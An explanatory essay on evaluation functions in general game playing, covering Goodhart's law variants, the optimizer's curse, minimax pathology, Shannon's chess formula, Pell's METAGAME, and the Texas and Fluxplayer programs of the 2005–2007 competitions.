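# Heuristic evaluation in general game playing: when proxies for winning fail in unseen games

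## Evaluation functions, proxies and Goodhart's law

General game playing is a field of artificial intelligence that studies programs that can play games they were not built for. A general game player receives the rules when the match begins and must then play without human help. Chess programs such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, are the product of years of human work on a single game. The programmers of a general game player cannot build in knowledge of a specific game because they do not know which game it will play.

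Most interesting games are too large to search to the end, so the program has to judge unfinished positions. It usually counts something, such as the pieces left on the board, and treats a high count as a sign of a likely win. The count is a proxy, a quantity that the program optimises in place of winning. Such proxies often work, but they can fail for two different reasons. The count may not predict winning in the current game as it did in the game where people learned to trust it. Or it may be a fair guide to ordinary positions, but the program's search finds unusual ones where it is misleading.

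### Searching a game tree

A game tree has the current position at its root. Each legal move leads to a new position, and every line of play ends in a terminal position, where the rules assign the players their rewards. This reward, called the terminal payoff, is the true objective, and everything else a program measures matters only as a guide to it. Textbooks often write a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

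In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can value any position by working backwards from the ends of the game tree. At each step, it takes the highest value among the possible next positions if it is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is to move, assuming the opponent will choose what is worst for the program. The value at the root is the minimax value, the best result the program can force against perfect play.

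Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 legal positions, and a computer can run through them all. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, puts the figure for chess at about 10^47. With w moves available at each turn, looking d moves ahead produces w^d final positions, so each extra step multiplies the work. Programs therefore stop at a fixed depth and score whatever positions they find there with an evaluation function. The usual form is a weighted sum,

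h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s),

where s is the position, each f is a feature (a number computed from the position) and each c is a weight. Minimax then runs exactly as before, with these scores in the place of payoffs.

The substitution can change the choice of move. To teach the procedure, Plaat uses a small tree in which the program has three moves and the opponent three replies to each. Every final position has both a value and a material count, and if the value is read as the payoff, the tree looks like this:

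| Program's move | Payoffs after the three replies | Lowest payoff | Material right after the move | Material after the three replies | Lowest material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 7, 3, 4 | 3 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 | 7 | 2, 9, 4 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 | 1 | 3, 7, 1 | 1 |

B has the best payoff, and a program that counts material immediately after its own move picks it. A program that looks one reply further picks A, because A guarantees it 3 units of material. The deeper search therefore makes the worse choice, with a payoff of 1 instead of 2. Plaat chose the numbers only to explain the effect, so they don't show how often it happens, and he reports that it is infrequent in practice. But the mechanism is general. Taking a maximum over many uncertain scores tends to favour the ones that are too high.

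### Rules that arrive at run time

General game players competed mainly in the International General Game Playing Competition, organised by a group at Stanford University. It ran from 2005 to 2016, according to *Regular Games* (2025). Genesereth and Björnsson describe the format in *The International General Game Playing Competition*. A central program, the game manager, sends each player its role, the rules and two time limits. The start clock sets how long the player may study the rules before play begins, and the play clock sets how long it has for each move. The organisers liked variants of familiar games, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or nine games of tic-tac-toe in parallel.

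The rules are written in the Game Description Language as logical statements. A position is the list of facts that currently hold, for example that a cell contains a white rook. A few reserved words mark the players, the opening facts, the legal moves, the facts that follow from a move, the conditions that end the game and the payoff for each player, on a scale from 0 to 100. A program can deduce its legal moves and their results from these statements. Each deduction takes time, which further reduces how deep the program can search.

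No other word in the description has a fixed meaning. Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone (2006), in *Automatic Heuristic Construction in a Complete General Game Player*, report that the competition organisers scrambled the names so that they gave no hints either. A statement that 2 follows 1, originally "succ 1 2", might reach the player as "tcsh pico cpio". Their program could still recognise an ordering, because a chain of such statements has the same structure whatever the words are. It also used structure to look for boards. It treated any fact with three parts as a possible board (column, row, contents), played random games, and rejected the candidate if a cell ever held two things at once. A program therefore has to work out what a piece is before it can use even a simple heuristic such as counting pieces.

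### Four common heuristics

Kuhlmann and colleagues define a feature as a number calculated from the game state that might correlate with the outcome. A heuristic is a feature with a sign that indicates whether higher values are good or bad. Four heuristics recur throughout the literature.

Material is the number or total value of the pieces a player owns. It helps in chess and checkers, where Plaat calls it the dominant factor in the strength of a position. Mobility is the number of legal moves a player has, sometimes expressed as a share of all the moves in the game. It helps in Othello, a disc-flipping game in which good players try to keep many moves open. Inverse mobility rewards leaving the opponent few moves. The clearest case is the L game, which Edward de Bono invented for a four-by-four board. A player who cannot move the L-shaped piece to a new position loses, so players win by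 restricting the opponent.

Goal proximity measures how close a position is to satisfying the winning condition. A program can count how many of the facts true in a winning position are already true, or measure the distance to the goal. This works well in Hallway, a competition game in which each player tries to move a pawn across a chessboard and can place up to four walls to obstruct the other. Kuhlmann and colleagues gave their player a heuristic that rewarded moving the pawn forward, and it won all 15 matches against an opponent that searched without a heuristic. Players choosing at random win about 20% of the time. The researchers picked the heuristic by hand from those the program had generated, so the result is better evidence for the feature than for a program's ability to find it.

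None of these proxies is reliable in every game. In Nothello, a reversed Othello from the 2005 competition, the player with the fewest discs at the end wins. Kuhlmann's program generated a maximising and a minimising version of each heuristic, and with the minimising version it again won 15 matches out of 15. In ordinary Othello, the player with the most discs at the end wins, yet strong programs try to hold few discs in the early middle game. Genesereth and Björnsson conclude that such general heuristics usually beat random play but do not perform well in all games. Their example is Cluneplayer, the 2005 champion, which lost the 2006 final by giving away pieces to reduce its opponent's moves.

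### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The same problem arises in economics. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. Strathern gave the law its more familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes.

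Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four mechanisms. In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a favourable error. A program that compares many moves will tend to pick one that its evaluation happens to overrate. They consider this variant unavoidable whenever the measure is inexact.

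The *extremal* variant arises when selecting for a proxy leads to cases where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. An evaluation fitted to ordinary chess games, where the sides seldom differ by more than a few pawns, might lead a program to grab every pawn it can while leaving its king exposed to mate. This may happen because the formula was only a local approximation, or because the true relationship changes past some threshold.

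In the *causal* variant of Goodhart's law, the optimiser raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. In chess, the better side usually has more legal moves because its pieces are well developed, but a program can also gain legal moves by bringing its queen out early, without developing its other pieces.

The *adversarial* variant requires another agent with its own goals. An opponent who knows that a program counts pieces can offer a pawn whose capture leads to a forced loss a few moves beyond the program's search depth. Minimax only partly protects against this, because it assumes the opponent is trying to lower the program's evaluation, while a real opponent is trying to win and may be willing to raise that evaluation along the way.

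Goodhart's law does not imply that proxies are generally harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a correlation between proxy and target in some reference population does not establish that maximising the proxy maximises the target, but also that the Goodhart mechanisms do not imply that stronger optimisation always reduces performance. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. The weak form gives way to the strong one under heavy optimisation, as extreme errors in the proxy become more common relative to extreme values of the goal.

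### Ten equal moves

A simple calculation illustrates the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Suppose a program compares ten moves, each of which wins exactly half the time. It estimates each move's chance of winning with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the program chooses the move with the highest one, and the largest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen move's estimated chance of winning is therefore on average 0.50 + 1.54 × 0.1 = 0.654, or about 65%, although its true chance is 50%. Any one estimate has only a 7% chance of exceeding 65%, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 50%.

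James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures. The inflation grows with the number of options, but each added option increases it by less. The best-looking move appears to win 56% of the time with two candidates, 60% with four and 65% with ten. With thirty, it would appear to win about 70% of the time.

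So far the program has lost nothing, since every move was equally good. A loss needs something better to pass over. Add a move that wins 60% of the time, and let the evaluation be exact for that move. Against one noisy rival, the program wrongly prefers the rival 16% of the time and wins about 58% of its games. Against ten, at least one rival looks better than 60% in 82% of cases, and the program's winning rate falls to about 52%. The evaluation is no worse than before. The program has merely compared more candidates. (Had all the estimates been equally noisy, the highest-scoring move would still have been the sensible choice.)

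The effect is weaker in real positions for two reasons. First, moves differ in quality. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give revised figures for three options whose true values are spread apart. With moves that win 40%, 50% and 60% of the time and the same error as before, the program picks the best move 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 5.4 percentage points on average. With moves that win 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, it picks the best move 92% of the time and overrates its choice by 2.1 points. Second, errors are often shared. Two moves from the same position leave most of the board unchanged, so an evaluation that overrates one will probably overrate the other, and an error common to all the candidates cannot affect the choice between them.

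Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to pull each estimate towards what one expected before seeing it. This removes the curse if the prior expectations are right. Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities are to come from. This is hard to answer for a general game player, whose only record of the new game is what it can simulate before the start clock runs out.

### When a heuristic keeps its meaning

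A heuristic keeps its meaning if its relation to winning has the same sign and about the same strength in another game and under stronger search. Let p(x, g, k) be the probability of winning game g from positions where the heuristic's feature has value x, among those reached by a search of strength k. The heuristic keeps its meaning to the extent that p depends only on x.

When p changes with the game, the result is a transfer failure: the heuristic makes the player lose more games, even when the player optimises it only weakly. Maximising discs in Nothello is an example. Near the end of the game, a program that used the disc count to choose between just two moves would tend to choose the worse one. In a Goodhart failure, the proxy is informative to begin with and optimising it causes the loss. This happened to the program that fell from 58% to 52% while the game and the evaluation stayed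 the same.

A lost match seldom shows whether the heuristic failed to transfer to the new game or the search exploited its errors. A heavy defeat under strong search fits either explanation, because deeper search on a heuristic with the wrong sign can also make the program better at reaching positions it should avoid. Telling the two apart requires comparing several search strengths within one game. If the heuristic does harm even when it only breaks ties between a few moves, it has failed to transfer, but if it helps there and hurts at greater depth, the search is exploiting its errors. Kuhlmann and colleagues ran their Nothello and Hallway matches with 60-second clocks, and fifteen wins out of fifteen are good evidence that both heuristics had the right sign in those games. The matches did not test whether the heuristics would have held up with an hour for each move.

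## 1950 to 1993: deeper search on imperfect evaluations, and a player for a whole class of games

### Shannon's score for a chess position

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, set out how a computer could play chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). With about 30 legal moves per turn and 40 moves a side, he put the number of possible lines of play at 10^120. A machine that checked a million lines a second would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. He therefore proposed to search a few moves ahead and to score the positions found there with a formula, which in condensed notation reads:

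score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m + further terms

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's. The letters k to p are for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. The letter w is for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are hard to defend, and m is for legal moves.

The weights determine how much of one feature offsets another. Ten extra legal moves are worth a pawn, and two isolated pawns lower the score as much as a missing pawn. The king's weight of 200 stands in for checkmate, so the formula treats the true objective as one more piece. This weight exceeds the rest of the sum combined, so no amount of material can make up for a lost king.

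Shannon wrote that the piece values hold "other things being equal (!)". The principles behind the formula are generalisations from many games, and he thought each probably had a counterexample. The weights of 0.5 and 0.1 were his rough estimates, and he recommended settling such values by experiment. He meant the formula only for the middle game. An exposed king, for example, is a weakness only until the endgame, so a feature can stop being a reliable guide even within chess.

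Shannon's most important condition was that the formula applies only to quiet positions. If White captures a queen and Black is about to recapture, White is a queen ahead for only one move, and a program that evaluates the position at that point badly overrates White's advantage. Shannon wanted the search to continue through captures and checks until the position settled, for at least two moves and at most about ten. The evaluation would then measure only lasting advantages, and the search would handle the tactics.

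The psychiatrist Eliot Slater replied with *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, which drew on master tournaments and matches from 1914 onwards. He thought Shannon's list of features was too long and proposed three (material, structure and function), with weights calculated from positions whose value was already known. This method replaces guesswork with data, but only from positions that masters chose to enter, while a searching program also has to score the many strange positions that masters avoid.

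### What a useful evaluation has to do

One test of an evaluation is how many games it wins. Shannon suggested that a higher-level program could vary an evaluation's terms and weights and keep those that won most often, but he thought the methods known at the time were not very practical. Jens Christensen and Richard Korf gave a general criterion in 1986 in *A Unified Theory of Heuristic Evaluation Functions and its Application to Learning*. They argued that a useful evaluation determines the outcome of a search and stays constant along a line of best play.

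The exact minimax value equals the payoff when the game ends, and best play never changes it, because the value of a position is defined as the value of its best successor. Working backwards from the final positions shows that it is the only function with both properties.

By this criterion, an imperfect evaluation's inconsistency is a measurable error. A material count changes by nine points and back during an exchange of queens, so it fails the test in the middle of the exchange, where Shannon refused to use it. A program can also compare its score for a position with the score it gets by searching a little further, and adjust its weights to reduce the difference. Christensen and Korf had a program learn relative values for the chess pieces this way.

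The method uses nothing specific to chess, so it is attractive for a game nobody has studied. But consistency alone is weak evidence that the scores predict winning. A function that returns zero for every position is perfectly consistent, and a mistaken evaluation can stay consistent as far as the program can search. The scores are tied to winning only where the program reaches the end of a game.

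### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Programmers had meanwhile settled on deeper search as a simpler remedy for a poor evaluation, and chess and checkers programs did get stronger that way. In *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), the computer scientist Dana Nau proved that deeper search need not improve play. He studied regular game trees in which every position where the choice matters has m right moves and n wrong ones, and he assumed that the evaluation makes independent errors. For almost every pattern of errors, and all but a few values of m and n, the chance of choosing a right move tends to m/(m + n) as the search deepens, which is the same as choosing at random. This happens because deeper search makes it more likely that all the moves receive the same score, and the program then has to choose at random.

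Donald Beal discovered the effect independently at about the same time, as Zuckerman and colleagues (2018) recount in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*. Judea Pearl then analysed the conditions under which it arises. The effect became known as minimax pathology.

A small model shows the cause. Every position offers two moves, and whether a position is won or lost is independent of its neighbours. Let p be the probability that the player to move can win. That player loses only if both moves give the opponent a winning position, which has probability p². For p to stay the same from level to level, it must equal 1 − p², so p is about 0.618.

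Now suppose the evaluation labels each position as won or lost and is wrong 5% of the time, independently for each position. The program could apply it directly to the current position, with a 5% chance of error. It could instead look one move ahead, evaluate the two positions it can reach, and call the current position won if either is labeled won. The table describes those two positions from the point of view of the player choosing the move.

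| The two moves lead to | How often | True result | The search errs if it misjudges | Chance of that | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lost positions | 38.2% | Loss | at least one of them | 9.75% | 3.72% |
| One won, one lost | 47.2% | Win | the won position only | 4.75% | 2.24% |
| Two won positions | 14.6% | Win | both | 0.25% | 0.04% |

The contributions add up to an error rate of 6.0%, so the search has made the verdict less reliable. Most of the errors come from lost positions, where neither of the two moves wins and mistaking either one for a win is enough to mislead the program. When the error rate is small, each level of search multiplies it by 2p, or about 1.24. Starting from 5%, the rate reaches 7.3% after two levels, 10.6% after four and 14.9% after six.

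Deeper search also makes the program choose the wrong move more often. Suppose it has one winning move and one losing move, and tosses a coin when they look equal. It chooses correctly 95% of the time if it evaluates the positions directly after its own move, 89.5% if it searches five moves ahead (counting both sides' moves), and 85.3% if it searches seven.

The error grows faster when players have more moves to choose from. If the share of won positions again stays constant from level to level, the error grows by a factor of about 1.4 per level with three moves per turn, 1.7 with six, and 2.6 with Shannon's chess figure of thirty. To offset this growth with thirty moves, the evaluation would have to make over 60% fewer errors with each extra level.

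This pathology is a pure Goodhart failure, since the game and the evaluation stay fixed and only the search changes. Later mathematical work treats search depth as one kind of optimisation pressure, and researchers have also found pathology in Monte Carlo tree search, which uses random playouts. Transfer failures can be worse. In Nau's trees, a deep search loses the information in the evaluation and drifts towards random play, while a heuristic with the wrong sign, like maximising discs in Nothello, can do worse than random.

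### Why ordinary games mostly escape

The model does not describe chess well, since Deep Blue searched deeply and was a strong player. The model's least realistic assumption is that the values of positions reached by alternative moves are independent. A chess move usually changes the position only a little, so a player who is far ahead after one move is probably far ahead after the alternatives too.

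In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (1983), Nau tested this explanation with two artificial games. Both use a board of winning and losing squares. The players take turns dividing the remaining board into equal strips and discarding all but one, until a single square is left and decides the game. In the P-game, Nau filled the squares at random. In the N-game, he gave each move a random value of +1 or −1 and made a square winning or losing according to the sum of the values of the moves that led to it, so squares reached through many of the same moves tended to have similar values. In both games, the evaluation was the proportion of remaining squares that favoured the player.

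He simulated 3,200 games for each setting and measured how often the program preferred a winning move to a losing one. These are the results seven moves from the end:

| Moves searched ahead | P-game, 2 choices per turn | P-game, 5 choices | N-game, 2 choices | N-game, 5 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% | 59.4% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 76.9% | 56.6% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% | 96.4% | 99.2% |
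| 4 | 79.7% | 55.5% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 53.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With five choices per turn, deeper search lowered the program's performance most of the way to chance in the P-game and raised it close to perfection in the N-game. The 5.6-point fall in the P-game is far outside sampling error. Because the games have the same moves and the same evaluation function, this is good evidence that related values protect against pathology. But the comparison is imperfect, because counting squares was already a much better guide in the N-game before any deep search, so the program had fewer errors to amplify there.

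The P-game with two choices suggests another reason deeper search can help. It helped there even though the squares are independent. Counting squares becomes more accurate as the board shrinks, and with so few moves to compare, this improvement probably outweighed the accumulated errors. This explanation is less convincing for chess. According to Nau, Pearl had shown that for a certain class of games the error must fall by more than half with each additional level to avoid pathology, and Nau himself calls chess evaluations notoriously inaccurate in the endgame.

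Pearl also found that pathology disappeared from his model when he scattered early endings through the tree. Chess has many early endings, since a player can blunder into checkmate at almost any stage. When a line of play reaches one, the search uses the actual payoff instead of an estimate, and a deeper search reaches more of them. Pearl's result is about model trees, but it is consistent with search being so valuable in games full of traps.

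Deeper search can still lead to worse decisions, an effect called pathology. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found it in some situations in two chess endgames, the African game kalah and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. They traced it to the number of available moves, the similarity of neighbouring positions and the number of distinct scores an evaluation can give. Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every game which both players can win should contain pathological regions. Their program is designed to recognise these regions and search less deeply there. In kalah, it outperformed ordinary minimax when the degree of pathology was large.

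Nau had tried a different remedy in 1983. His program treated each score as a probability of winning and combined the probabilities, instead of taking the highest or lowest. In the P-game this removed the pathology and produced clearly better individual moves, but in a tournament of 3,200 games the program won only slightly more often than minimax.

### Whose analysis wins the game?

The work on pathology took the evaluation function as given, but Barney Pell, a doctoral student at Cambridge, asked who had produced it. In *METAGAME* (1992) he argued that a program's victories at chess are weak evidence about the program and may measure how well the programmer understands chess. His reason was that people have usually done the interesting work beforehand, by choosing the features, setting the weights and deciding which positions are worth storing.

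Pell illustrated the point with a thought experiment, the Gamer's Dilemma. A researcher will soon receive the rules of some game, has a fixed time to write a program for it, and earns money for each game the program wins or draws against skilled players. If the game is chess, the field's experts can recommend the best chess program. Otherwise they can recommend fast search, but search needs an evaluation function, and Pell thought the experts had very little to offer on how to find good features.

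He did not think machine learning had solved the problem, since most learning programs of the time improved by watching or playing stronger opponents. Two beginners playing each other would seldom discover the value of a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), because promoting it takes a series of careful moves that neither has a reason to try. Later work has weakened this objection more than his others. Plaat describes how programs have since taught themselves chess and Go and beaten world champions. But those programs practiced each game a great deal, and a player that has just received the rules has no time for that.

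Pell's solution was a contest in which programmers would know the class of games in advance but not the games themselves, which a public generator would produce for the tournament. Pell (1992) defined such a class in *METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games*. Two players move pieces on a rectangular board, whose left and right edges may be joined to form a cylinder. A piece can leap straight to a square, ride along a line of empty squares or hop over other pieces. It may capture by landing on an enemy piece, by jumping over it or by moving directly away from it, and the captured piece may leave the game or return under either player's control. Players win by eliminating certain pieces, by leaving a player without a move or by bringing a piece to a particular square. The rules are the same for each player, as seen from that player's end of the board.

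Chess, checkers, Chinese chess and shogi all fit this description. So do lose-chess and lose-checkers, in which the players try to get rid of their pieces. Both came with Pell's software, *METAGAME Game-Playing Workbench 2.0.0*. A programmer who decided in advance whether having more pieces is good or bad would be wrong for some games in the class.

### Piece values from the rules

Pell's own player, METAGAMER, was the subject of his doctoral thesis, *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (1993). METAGAMER reads the rules of a game and builds an evaluation function for an ordinary search program. Pell gave it general ideas, which he called advisors, and the program derives a specific version of each for the game it is playing.

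Mobility is the clearest example. In *deriving piece values from mobility*, a post to an internet discussion group, Pell (1993) printed METAGAMER's calculations for the chess pieces. The program places each piece on an otherwise empty board and counts the squares it can reach in one move. It then counts the squares the piece could reach eventually, halving the credit for each further move. A rook can reach 14 squares in one move and the other 49 in two. With one point for the square it stands on, that gives 1 + 14/2 + 49/4 = 20.25. The program takes both counts on average and from the best square, and the value of the piece is the sum of these four numbers.

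| Piece | Average moves on an empty board | METAGAMER's value | Rescaled so that the queen is 9 | Shannon's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 22.75 | 95.7 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Rook | 14.0 | 68.5 | 6.4 | 5 |
| Bishop | 8.75 | 44.7 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Knight | 5.25 | 39.9 | 3.8 | 3 |
| Pawn | 0.875 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 1 |

The order is right, and the bishop and knight come out close together. One-move mobility alone would put the bishop far ahead. The mathematician Noam Elkies pointed out in the same discussion that a bishop is worth less than its mobility suggests because it never leaves squares of one colour. The count of eventual moves allows for this, since a knight can reach every square and a bishop only half of them. The pawn is valued too low, partly because Pell had switched off everything except mobility for this demonstration, and a pawn's main asset is that it can become a queen.

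Other ideas adapt similarly. METAGAMER can find the squares from which a given piece has the most moves, so it needs no rule that the centre is good. A knight has eight moves in the middle of a chessboard and two in a corner, but on a cylindrical board the side edges no longer restrict it. For promotion, the program considers how far a piece is from the promotion rank and what the game's rules allow it to become. Other advisors count the types of enemy piece that a piece can capture and the types that cannot capture it.

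These calculations also have gaps. A piece that moves by hopping over others has nothing to hop over on an empty board, so METAGAMER gave it no fixed mobility value, though it did count the hops available in the current position. One reader of Pell's thesis announcement objected that piece values can change during a game, and that the worth of two bishops depends on whether they stand on squares of different colours. Pell agreed that one could do better than adding up fixed values. In experiments, he had added features of the current position to a program with fixed values and measured the gain across a class of games.

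Pell tested METAGAMER on generated games that he had not seen before the competition, and on chess and checkers against people and specialised programs. He reports that its knowledge was useful in the new games, and that it was competitive the first time it played each of them, without learning from experience. In chess and checkers, it arrived at some strategies that are built into specialised programs. The generated games are better evidence, because Pell knew chess and checkers when he chose the advisors. He had still written the advisors and defined the class that the generated games came from, so METAGAMER relied on human analysis of the class instead of each game.

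Pell recognized the risk that a naive but fast program might still outplay more sophisticated ones in a restricted class of games. *Metagame and General Game Playing*, a later review, praises the idea but calls the class ad hoc, with a long definition full of special cases. Thielscher (2009), in *New Trends in General Game Playing*, nevertheless starts the history of the field with Pell's thesis. His history then moves to the first general game playing competition in 2005, which replaced Pell's chess-like class with any finite game without chance or hidden information.

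## 2005 to 2007: evaluations read from the rules of a new game

Pell's rule language included a word for pieces. But from 2005, a player had to identify the board, the pieces and their connection to winning on its own during the start clock, which lasted between one and forty minutes. The University of Texas player, by Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone, listed whatever it could count and tried both maximizing and minimizing each count. Fluxplayer, by Stephan Schiffel and Michael Thielscher in Dresden, measured how close a position came to satisfying the winning condition.

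### From rule patterns to features

The Texas player compares the rules of the game with stored templates, which fix the form of a rule but leave the names open. The template for a counter, for example, matches any rule by which a fact that holds for y now will hold for z after the next move, if z comes after y in some ordering. The rule that advances the move number in a small chess variant fits this template, whatever the organisers call the counter. The program leaves such counters out of the positions it stores so that it can recognise the same board when it recurs later in the search.

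Once the program has found a board, it calls any object that occupies a cell a marker, and a marker that is only ever in one cell at a time a piece. A lone white rook is a piece, while the discs in Othello are markers. The program first assumes that every object is a piece, then rules out those that appear in two cells at once during random play. It spends the first tenth of the start clock on these simulations and visits at least 50 positions. Kuhlmann and colleagues found that the set of identified boards and pieces usually stopped changing after about three moves. The program also looks for quantities, which are facts with a value on an ordered scale, such as a player's money.

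Each structure then gives the program a fixed set of features:

| Structure found | Features |
|---|---|
| Ordered board with pieces | Each piece's row and column; the distance between each pair of pieces; the sum of those distances |
| Board without pieces | Number of markers of each type |
| Quantity | Its amount |

The list does not include mobility. The program also does not use the winning condition when it builds these features, because the researchers thought such conditions could be arbitrarily complex.

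### Two heuristics from every feature

The program turns each feature into one heuristic that maximises it and one that minimises it. Let V(s) be the feature's value in position s, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let R⁻ and R⁺ be the lowest and highest payoffs the player can receive. The two heuristics are:

H_max(s) = 1 + R⁻ + (R⁺ − R⁻ − 2) · V(s)

H_min(s) = 1 + R⁻ + (R⁺ − R⁻ − 2) · (1 − V(s))

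Payoffs run from 0 to 100 and both heuristics run from 1 to 99, so every estimate ranks above a certain loss and below a certain win. In Hallway, the race between two pawns, a pawn on its starting row scores 1 and each row it advances adds 12.25.

Nothello, the reversed Othello, shows why the program needs both versions. Its board has a few more corner squares, but the program finds the same markers in both games and derives the same disc counts from them. If it could only maximise its own count, it would play Nothello to lose. Keeping both versions ensures that one has the right sign whenever the disc count matters, but it also gives each good heuristic an exact opposite, and the program has to tell them apart.

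### Choosing between opposite recommendations

At the 2005 competition, the program had roughly two dozen heuristics and almost 200 processes running in parallel. Each process searched from the current position with one heuristic, or with none, and sent back the best move it had found. If a search without a heuristic reached the end of every line of play, the main program chose that search's move, which was certain to be optimal. Otherwise it preferred moves from deeper searches.

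Search depth is of little use for deciding whether to maximise or minimise a feature. Computing a disc count takes the same time either way, so neither search has a built-in advantage. *Knowledge-Based General Game Playing* (Schiffel, 2011) describes the final choice as a majority vote among the processes. A vote has a similar weakness, because each maximising heuristic has a minimising counterpart that gets about as many votes. Kuhlmann and colleagues called a principled choice between heuristics an open challenge.

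This is why they chose the heuristics by hand in their Nothello and Hallway matches. They did the same in a third game, Farmers, and did not revise any choice afterwards. The opponents had no heuristic.

| Game | Heuristic chosen by the researchers | Wins | Win rate of random play | Chance that random play does as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothello | Fewest own discs | 15 of 15 | Just under 50% | About 1 in 100,000 |
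| Hallway | Own pawn furthest forward | 15 of 15 | About 20% | About 1 in 100 billion |
| Farmers | Most own money | 11 of 25 | 35% | 23% |

Farmers is a trading game for three players. They buy and sell cotton, cloth, wheat and flour, and can save up for a farm or factory that produces more goods. After ten rounds, the richest player wins. The program won 11 of 25 matches, which is compatible with a true win rate from about a quarter to nearly two thirds. It would have needed 14 wins for a statistically significant result. The heuristic may be weak here even though money decides the game. Buying a factory lowers a player's money at first, so the heuristic penalizes the purchase unless the search extends far enough ahead to include the later profit.

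People chose the heuristics, so even the two clear results do not show that the program could pick the right sign. The researchers also reported no matches with the opposite heuristics, which would have shown how much a wrong sign weakens play.

For the 2006 competition, Kuhlmann and colleagues replaced the parallel searches with an internal tournament, in which the program tried to find its best heuristic before the match began. This is a better test of sign because actual wins and losses decide it, but it needs many games. If the right version of a heuristic beats its opposite 60% of the time, it has only a 79% chance of being ahead after 15 games and about a 98% chance after 101. Later researchers measured signs over hundreds of games. Kuhlmann returned to comparing simple evaluation functions in his doctoral thesis, *Automated domain analysis and transfer learning in general game playing*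 (2010). According to Schiffel, he concluded that the main remaining problem was to cut the generated features down to a number that a program could learn from.

### Scoring how nearly the goal is satisfied

Fluxplayer avoids the choice by taking its evaluation from the rule that defines a win. Schiffel and Thielscher (2007), in *Fluxplayer*, treat this rule as a logical formula and use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to score how nearly a position satisfies it. The program builds the score from the smallest parts of the formula upwards:

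- A fact scores p if it holds in the position and 1 − p if it does not.
- "Not A" scores 1 minus the score of A.
- "A and B" scores T(a, b), where a and b are the scores of A and B.
- "A or B" scores 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b).

Schiffel and Thielscher set p below 1 because the simplest choice, p = 1 with multiplication for T, would give a goal with one missing condition a score of 0, the same as a goal with every condition missing. The score would stay at 0 until the program had won. But with p below 1, multiplication penalises long goals. If each true fact scores 0.75, three true facts together score only 0.42, which is closer to false than to true. In Schiffel's example, a player can win by building a tower of three blocks or a tower of a thousand, and multiplication gives a nearly finished small tower a higher score than a finished large one.

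Fluxplayer corrects this with a threshold t:

T′(a, b) = 1 − ((1 − a)^q + (1 − b)^q)^(1/q)

T(a, b) = max(T′(a, b), t) if a and b are both above 0.5, and T′(a, b) otherwise.

Schiffel set the constants by hand to p = 0.75, t = 0.55 and q = 15 and used the same values for every game. A goal with three conditions then scores 0.193 when none holds, 0.215 when one holds, 0.250 when two hold and 0.731 when all three hold. The score exceeds 0.5 only if the whole formula is true.

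The program also has to consider when the game ends, because a player can meet the winning condition before the game is over, or reach the end without meeting it. For each possible payoff v, let goal(v) be the condition for receiving it. Fluxplayer scores "goal(v) or the game has ended" if goal(v) already holds, and "goal(v) and the game has not ended" if it does not. It therefore tries to finish the game once it has met the condition and to prolong the game until then. Schiffel combines the results into one evaluation, where h(v, s) is the score for payoff v:

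h(s) = 100 × Σ v · h(v, s) / Σ v

If a game ends when a player has no legal moves, prolonging it means keeping moves available. Fluxplayer then behaves as if it had a mobility heuristic, although nobody programmed one.

### When a satisfied condition is a step backwards

Schiffel states this method assumes that players can reach the goal gradually and that most facts stay the same from one position to the next. If so, conditions that a player has satisfied will usually stay satisfied.

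A puzzle with three blocks shows how the assumption can fail. The player moves one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top of it. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. At the start, C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The shortest solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly. Fluxplayer's formula gives these scores for the goal:

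| Position | Conditions satisfied | Goal score | Moves still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 of 2 | 0.215 | 3 |
| After moving C to the table | 0 of 2 | 0.215 | 2 |
| After moving C onto B | 0 of 2 | 0.215 | 3 |
| After moving B onto C | 1 of 2 | 0.250 | 4 |

A program that looks one move ahead puts B on C, the only move that satisfies a condition. This leaves it further from winning than at the start, because it has to take B off again before it can free A.

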